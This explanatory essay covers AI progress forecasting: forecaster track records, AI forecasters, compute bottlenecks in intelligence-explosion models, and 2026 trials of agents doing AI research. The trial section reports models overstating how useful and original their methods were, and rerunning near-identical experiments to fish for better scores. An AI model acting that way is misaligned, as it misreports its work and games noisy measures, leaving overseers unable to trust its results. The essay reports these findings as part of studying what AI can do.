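Some forecasters did not consistently underestimate AI progress. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the coming year from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, where the score was 40.7%, and 1.1 on RE-Bench, where the score was 1.13. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. The medians were somewhat too high on one software benchmark and about 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark.

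These people forecast FrontierMath results months before the institute's experts did, with less information, and came closer. Within the group, those who expected machine intelligence by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, so the group's accuracy doesn't clearly favour short timelines. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still give a distant date if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of general ability. Even this group forecast only $16 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

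Leaders of AI companies erred in the other direction and were, in Todd's judgment, a little too optimistic. He suggests that reading their "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. Some of their forecasts failed. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Others remain open, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's January 2025 forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. If Todd's rule also held over years, "the end of 2027" would mean some time between then and the end of 2033, which is still well before the panel's 2050.

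The LessWrong post *2025 in AI predictions* found that public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated how far AI would advance, which is the opposite of Todd's conclusion. Both can be right, because the post's author picked from published predictions, and people tend to publish predictions when they expect something dramatic. The institute asks everyone on its panel the same questions, including those who expect little to change.

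### How likely a sharp acceleration is

None of the scored questions concerned the pace of AI progress itself. METR and the institute did ask about that pace in the pilot study mentioned earlier, on whether six years of progress would fit into two, but the study had only eight experts and ten superforecasters. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) gives the details.

The study measured progress in effective compute. Participants had to imagine how much more computing power a team would have needed to match a new model using an older model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt. The threefold pace had to last two years, ending before 2029, so it would have to begin by the start of 2027. If 2027 kept the old average pace, 2028 alone would need five years' worth of progress.

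Both groups thought that improvements in training after the initial large run were the most likely to speed up. They doubted that physical computing power would grow much faster, and METR notes that even maintaining its current growth rate may take more investment than companies can sustain.

Participants also gave estimates assuming that AI had come to outperform human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. Superforecasters raised their chance of a threefold pace by 2029 from 8% to 18%, while the experts barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Both groups still thought it unlikely. If these estimates are right, most of what limits AI progress would remain after AI had taken over much of the research, and extrapolating from the human era would be less of a mistake than it seems.

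These estimates could be far off. With eight people, one changed answer can shift the median, and on several questions participants disagreed by factors of hundreds or more. The experts also gave much more weight than the superforecasters to a panel of specialists agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. Given such agreement, the experts thought a threefold pace more likely than not, while some superforecasters still doubted it.

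The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The median expert gave each of four extreme events a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The events included world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. A gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold pace. Experts generally took a threefold pace to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow things down. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did in the 2022 tournament, which is a reason to give the experts somewhat more weight, though those questions were about test scores rather than society.

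### From missed benchmarks to AGI dates

The table provides less evidence than it appears to that forecasters who were years too slow about mathematics are decades too slow about AGI. Mathematics scores, programming scores and time horizons all rise when the underlying models improve, so underestimating the models once leads to errors on all three. Epoch AI notes that scores on several of these benchmarks move together, perhaps because they measure one general factor. If so, a forecaster who misjudged that factor would get most of the questions in the table wrong.

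Benchmarks also differ from jobs. RE-Bench problems come with quick feedback and rarely involve several tasks at once, while real AI research can mean working with millions of lines of code. The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so meeting it depends on the work AI is worst at. Forecasters can no longer learn anything about that work from a benchmark on which models have already reached 94%.

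How much to correct AGI forecasts for this bias depends on whether the arrival of AGI will be more like a rising test score or more like a change in the economy. In the summer of 2025, the experts expected FrontierMath scores to take about five and a half years to reach 75%, but models passed that in little more than one, over four times as fast. Dividing the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 by four would move a 2050 forecast to 2032. Forecasts of output and employment have needed no correction so far, and on that basis the date would stay at 2050. People who disagree about timelines mostly disagree already about which comparison is right.

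Individual forecasters can learn from their errors, at least in short-range forecasts. Todd traces the early errors to two mistakes. One was forecasting halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, in case the faster one didn't last. The other was misreading benchmark scores near the bottom of the scale, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and forecast more accurately afterward.

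The views of the panel as a whole have changed less. In its first and eighth waves, it rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

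Todd's account mostly shows forecasters failing to extrapolate far enough, which would have been a mistake even if humans had done all the research. Fully trusting the trend since 2024 would have avoided much of the error without any theory of AI speeding up its own development, though Todd does admit to having put too little weight on further acceleration. Some panellists who expected rapid progress did cite AI improving itself as a reason, and others answered that energy, data or chips would hold progress back. But if the pace rises again, even forecasters who have learned to trust the present trend will underestimate progress.

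### AI systems as forecasters

If people underestimate AI, perhaps AI could make the forecasts. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of language models on real events. Its main measure is a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, adjusted for question difficulty. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 before adjustment. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. Based on the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

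In February 2026, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, its median expert by 2030 and its median member of the public by 2033. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), from the company Good Judgment, argues against reading much into AI beating that score. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the models answer new questions. Many of those questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. Many models also take the test every two weeks, so one could eventually beat the human score by luck. Several superforecasters who gave an early date also said that beating the score wouldn't mean much.

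Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its complaints about the test are fair. Superforecasters still led the overall table in early 2026. Good Judgment calculates that they were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI on questions taken from prediction markets.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July 2026, reports that humans took the top two places in Metaculus's spring tournament and an AI built by the start-up Preseen came third. Professional forecasters were still ahead of models working without extra software. Software that guides a model through its research helps about as much as nine months of improvement in the model, and on that basis the post predicts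 that the best AI systems will match the professionals in about six months. It describes AI as slightly better at finance and people as slightly better at everything else.

AI systems that forecast well on questions that resolve quickly may be no better than people at carrying that skill over to AGI. Astral Codex Ten doubts that AI forecasters do as well on long-range and very strange questions, and notes that AI specialists have sometimes beaten superforecasters on questions about AI. The post's author, who still hopes for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, asked two of the systems how likely one was and got answers of 1% and 2.2%.

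The 2022 tournament comes closest to testing whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100, and found almost no correlation. Identifying the best short-range forecasters would therefore not have shown which long-range view to believe. The tournament's next questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

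## Whether scarce computing power holds automated research back

If METR's superforecasters are right that the pace would still be unlikely to triple even after AI outperformed human researchers, something other than labour limits AI research. That limit is usually thought to be computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and extra AI labour doesn't immediately produce more chips.

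Researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether a new training method works. They train one small model with the method and one without, compare the two, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes if the result looks good. This uses a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a released model.

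AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they use computing power that the experiments they propose need. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

A large gain in research labour can produce a much smaller gain in overall AI progress. The post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering is 1.6 times faster, but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

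Even people who expect an intelligence explosion think research compute matters. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that the explosion would be delayed by a year if, from January 2027, companies could use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable.

The shortage isn't permanent, because better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the research loop. It can also meet obstacles, such as the local opposition that helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest over months or a few years, when a sudden acceleration would also matter most to a forecast.

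### Two ways to combine labour and compute

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of each input into an amount of output. Let $R$ be research effort, $L$ research labour (human and AI together), $E$ experiment compute, and $\alpha$ the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. The Cobb–Douglas function is

$$R = L^{\alpha}E^{1-\alpha}.$$

Under this formula, 1% more labour always adds about $\alpha$% more effort, however scarce compute has become. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function drops that assumption:

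$$R = \left(\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is unrelated to the $\sigma$ in Burtsev's formula. When $\sigma$ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. When it equals 1, the CES function becomes Cobb–Douglas.

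Suppose that research labour rises tenfold, experiment compute stays fixed, and each has a weight of one half. Cobb–Douglas gives $10^{0.5}$, or 3.2 times the effort. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the CES function gives

$$R = \frac{1}{0.5/10 + 0.5/1} = 1.8.$$

More labour shrinks only the first term in the denominator. The second stays at 0.5, so effort cannot exceed 2, however much labour is added.

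| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | None |

The claim that compute is a bottleneck can therefore mean very different things. An elasticity of 0.5 caps the gain at 2, one of 0.8 caps it at 16, and one of 0.9 caps it at 512, which is hardly a limit. An estimate would have to be very precise to distinguish these cases.

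### When feedback sustains itself

Plenty of technologies help to improve themselves without running away. Better computer chips already power better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. To see when AI would be different, let $A$ be the level of algorithms, measured by how little training compute they need to reach a given capability. A standard model of innovation, due to the economist Charles Jones, makes the growth rate of $A$ proportional to

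$$R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is below 1.

Once AI does the research, effort depends on algorithms, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Suppose effort $R$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so it rises as algorithms improve only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is less than $\beta$, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the gains from a larger AI workforce, and growth slows.

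Now hold experiment compute fixed, so that only labour rises with $A$. Under Cobb–Douglas, effort then rises with $A^{\alpha}$, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$, and the condition becomes

$$\alpha\lambda > \beta.$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, each doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by 15% if all of research effort scales with algorithms. If compute is fixed and labour has a weight of one half, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7%, even though the laboratory and its AI are the same.

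With an elasticity below 1, the condition is much harder to meet. Once research effort reaches its ceiling, growth speeds up only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off an intelligence explosion.

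A laboratory that meets the condition may not meet it for long. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that the size of an explosion depends partly on how far algorithms are from the limits of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of training, after which further progress depends on improving the others. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

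### What past research returned

Nobody can observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly, but we can measure their ratio, $\lambda/\beta$, which is the return to research. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of ideas, so $\lambda/\beta$ equals the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of research effort. Feedback sustains itself if the return is above 1, or above $1/\alpha$ with fixed compute under Cobb–Douglas.

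*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from historical rates of improvement that the feedback from AI improving AI research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues put the return on research effort at almost exactly 1. They use a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, and they assume that research effort triples each year.

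Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency gains of about sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If effort still triples, a sixfold gain implies a return of 1.6 and a tenfold gain a return of 2.1. With fixed compute and a labour weight of one half, the feedback threshold is a return of 2. The older estimate is well below that threshold, the sixfold estimate is somewhat below it, and the tenfold estimate is just above it.

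The higher figures may overstate what AI could achieve without more chips, because some methods help large models a lot but barely help small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers the method and then scales up its training runs a thousandfold, the whole fourfold gain looks like algorithmic progress, though most of it depended on the extra compute.

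Davidson thinks this inflates the return only slightly, because companies probably compare each model with one from at most a year earlier, when training runs weren't much smaller. In Davidson's made-up figures, a gain of 3.3 times shrinks to 2.5 times once both sets of algorithms get the same compute, which lowers the return by about a quarter. That matters little if the return is 2, but it would turn 1.2 into 0.9.

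### Whether labour can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu made the most direct attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. They collected yearly figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. A firm that can easily replace staff with computing power will buy much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. They estimated $\sigma$ from the strength of that response.

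Counting raw computing power gives an estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. The estimate falls to −0.10 when compute is measured by how many experiments near the size of the best current model it could run. This second measure assumes that researchers can't learn much about a huge model from a tiny one. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model used, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

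The results conflict because they measure the price of compute differently. Relative to wages, a unit of computing power became much cheaper, but an experiment near the size of the largest models became more expensive because those models grew so fast. Over the same years, companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. Using the price per unit of computing power, that shift suggests companies were substituting compute for staff, but using the price per large experiment, it suggests they needed compute and could not easily replace it with staff.

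Both estimates are open to doubt. Allowing for the size of the best models changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The estimate near zero rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. It also makes research compute rise in step with model size regardless of prices, which probably pushes the estimate toward zero.

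Whitfill and Wu are co-authors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. The paper proposes a better test, in which a laboratory would randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so a cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

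### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

People who expect labour to substitute for computing power argue that a laboratory short of chips can use more labour to choose and design its experiments better, and so waste fewer runs. If a team can predict a method's effect at full size from a test a thousandth as large, it can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu's model includes AI's ability to extrapolate from small tests. In the model, a fixed advantage over human researchers, even a thousandfold one, raises the starting level of research but doesn't change whether feedback sustains itself. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, beyond what human researchers can do.

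Eth and Davidson also argue that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. If an experiment that needed a thousand chips now needs a hundred, the laboratory can run ten at once on the same chips, so progress in algorithms relieves the shortage. This works if researchers can keep testing at a fixed level of capability, but not if they always have to test near the best current model, because the same efficiency gain also makes that model better and raises the level at which they have to test.

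Evidence that some methods help only large models supports the sceptics, because small tests would miss the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further gains once they get ahead of the available training compute. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that help only large models because companies were scaling up and wanted them. A laboratory that couldn't get more chips would have good reason to look for methods that work without them, though nobody knows how many exist.

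### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine the estimates without having to settle the elasticity. (Whitfill and Cunningham had presented the main points in METR's *Notes* in July 2026.) On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, a model gains one point when its algorithms become about 15% more efficient. If the return to research is 1, a 15% efficiency gain takes 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if each new point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by at least 15%.

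They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Even this estimate is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the gain and because labour is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one half, the fourfold gain in labour only doubles effort, and the figure falls to about 4%.

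Naam (2026), a futurist and science fiction author, uses this model to make the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He expects very fast progress but calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A figure in that range is easy to get. If AI really makes staff twice as productive, not four times, and labour has a weight of one half, each point adds about 2%, a seventh of what the loop would need to sustain itself.

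Naam also argues that even maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid a slowdown. This follows from the Jones model, in which steady progress requires steadily growing effort. It would explain how AI could do a large share of the research without visibly speeding up progress. A forecaster who expected no acceleration could then be right about the date but wrong to credit human labour for the trend.

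The sceptical calculation's main weakness is that it averages over almost two years in which AI's usefulness changed a great deal. If staff productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average would still be 9% a point, but the latest figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues themselves say that the return is probably rising.

The threshold also depends on the old estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. With the sixfold estimate, the return to research is 1.6, and each point needs to add only about 9%, the same as the generous estimate of what it adds now. With the tenfold estimate, 7% is enough. So the calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop, though several uncertain numbers would all have to be favourable.

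Naam's article has a section headed "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration". Within six weeks, METR reported that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, although more computing power for experiments could explain some of the increase.

### What the newest figures change

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic released on 4 December 2026, provides unusually direct evidence on the role of training compute. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also says that Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically assumed more. A LessWrong commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* notes that the very largest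 models may still have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of them.

Some of the gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems. They came with almost no improvement in the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same prediction error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

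This weakens the idea that progress has to wait for ever larger training runs. It is much weaker evidence about experiments, to which the bottleneck argument applies. A company can train a model with little compute because its researchers used a great deal of compute finding out how, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. To settle the question, we would need to know how much experiment compute went into each gain in efficiency, but Kaplan's figures cover only the training of the finished models.

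Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish goes further, saying that capabilities may improve faster as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much (reported in Chinese in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

A competing interpretation of the same history is that growth in compute produced the better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a model on this assumption, which rules out an explosion in AI progress from software alone. Since 2019, compute has grown as steadily as AI's time horizon. If growth in compute drives both training and research, slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms, and extending the past trend would give too early a date for AGI.

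Growth in AI computing power seems to be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues had used an earlier Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold a year. The worked example holds compute fixed, but even 2.5-fold annual growth gives researchers more than six times as much computing power after two years. AI labour that doubles every few months could still outgrow it.

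Progress on one measure also need not carry over to others. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that prediction errors at OpenAI have been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of the models' abilities show no comparable acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow abilities could enter a self-sustaining loop of improvement while the date of AGI, which depends on the broad ones, changes much less.

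### How far off a forecast without feedback could be

Suppose a forecaster who ignores feedback expects AGI in ten years. Research effort and experiment compute have both been tripling each year, and the return to research is 1. Let AI researchers replace human ones from the first day, with their number growing in line with both chips and the efficiency of algorithms. Treat all progress as algorithmic, give labour and compute equal weight, and set $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both to 0.63. Only the elasticity then separates these dates:

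| Elasticity of substitution | Years to AGI | Error of the ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with compute growing only 2.5-fold a year | 11.7 | 1.7 years too early |
| 0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 0.6 years too late |
| 0.8 | 7.8 | 2.2 years too late |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 6.0 | 4.0 years too late |
| 2.58 | 3.8 | 6.2 years too late |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the error is small even though research effort ends up twice as large as it would have been. Effort was already tripling every year, so doubling it once puts research less than eight months ahead of schedule. After that, effort grows only as fast as compute does, and the pace of progress returns to normal. A lasting increase in pace requires effort to keep growing faster than it did before. This happens under Cobb–Douglas, where the pace settles at twice its old level, and at an elasticity of 2.58, where the pace keeps rising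 for as long as the supply of chips does.

A ten-year forecast is therefore about right if Whitfill and Wu's estimate of −0.10 holds, and six years too late if their estimate of 2.58 does. The assumption that AI can fully replace researchers today exaggerates the effect, since limits on data and on AI's judgement would delay it. A return to research above 1 would make the effect larger, and with a return above 2, progress never settles at a steady pace, even in the Cobb–Douglas case.

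Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same burst of progress would end within a few years and shorten the ten-year forecast by only a few months.

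## Tests of AI systems as AI researchers

A ten-year forecast that ignores feedback could be six years too late, but only if AI can replace human researchers from the first day. In 2026 several groups tested how close AI is to replacing them by giving whole research projects to agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks on their own. The agents did the engineering well but did most of the other work badly.

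### Three trials

In an Epoch AI trial reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Owen and Bye then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Humans had invented SDPO recently, and the models could not have read about it.

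GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but the model's method also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only what the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods the model had already learned. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively zero. Both models described their methods as more useful and more original than they were.

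A human team with the same chips might not have matched SDPO either. Owen and Bye chose a published success as the target, and most ideas for new training methods fail, so the 15% doesn't show how the models compare with an ordinary researcher. Fable 5's result may also be too low, because Anthropic limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

That limit also kept Fable 5 out of the trial in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The trial used research questions with no score to improve, taken from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was whether changes to a language model's internal weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use,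 chips for experiments and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the agents' personality paper a 2 and their detection paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers, but they made little progress on the research questions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

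Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the reviewers' complaints were specific. One objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could exist.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Models with the same index score can therefore differ a lot in how useful they are, which is a problem for forecasts that extrapolate the index. On research tasks, the models reused existing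 ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't train leading models, so its work is only a rough proxy for the work done inside an AI laboratory.

Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that, in a fourth test, five models also fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges. The agents had 12 hours and had to develop their own experiments and measures of success.

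### Where the agents' judgement failed

In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The agents then tested those hypotheses on small datasets, many of them artificial or picked by hand. An experiment that is too small usually shows no effect even when one exists, but the agents treated these failures as evidence against their hypotheses and moved on. Because they had begun with their most ambitious ideas, each false negative led them to a less ambitious one.

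The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It did not change its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents could call on an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the fault lay in the design of the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or an inability to let go of a first idea. The cause matters for forecasting because better instructions might help an agent that gives up too early but wouldn't help one that can't think of a better experiment.

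A model can give up early even on a method it seems to know. Epoch AI also tried a later model, Fable 5.1, which showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. It began to implement the paper's method, got several negative results and abandoned it, even though the method works.

Running more agents may not solve this. Salvaggio argues that self-improvement needs variety, but the agents in a swarm are copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same tasks. Letting agents choose their own questions hasn't produced much originality either. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picked its own questions and wrote five papers with no research input from people beyond one or two sentences setting the research area, though those sentences still changed the kind of research it produced. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low and found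 them acceptable or borderline for a workshop, but below the standard of a main conference.

### Research that is hard to grade

AI has improved fastest at code and mathematics partly because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. The method only works when grades are easy to produce and mostly right.

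Grading research with the kind of in-depth review Kirgis and colleagues used takes an expert days. If a training run needed 100,000 graded attempts, grading them at one day each would take one expert about 400 working years.

A numerical score helps less when it varies by chance. In Owen and Bye's task, each score required a training run, and scores varied from run to run. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best results, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. A company that rewarded a model for such scores would mostly be training it to rerun experiments.

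Human grades of research are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that repeating the review would have reversed about half of the acceptances. Paying for more grades can average out random disagreement, but not a bias that reviewers share. If reviewers like confident writing, for example, a model trained on their grades will learn to write confidently.

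If models can recognise poor research better than they can avoid producing it, companies could use AI grades as a training signal to close that gap quickly. Kirgis and colleagues' trial provides only weak evidence that models have this ability. Its AI reviewers raised many of the human experts' objections, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. The agents' own reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright, and one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. More worrying for this plan, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so training on their grades would reinforce whatever they already do.

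### Tests that run out

Forecasters can't tell from scores on existing tests how good models will be in a few years, because nobody has built tests hard enough for those models, as *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out. The post praises METR's time horizon as a way around this problem because the measure puts models of very different ability on one scale.

The time horizon now has the same problem. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the crossing point lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks. In March 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours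 for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest its tasks can measure.

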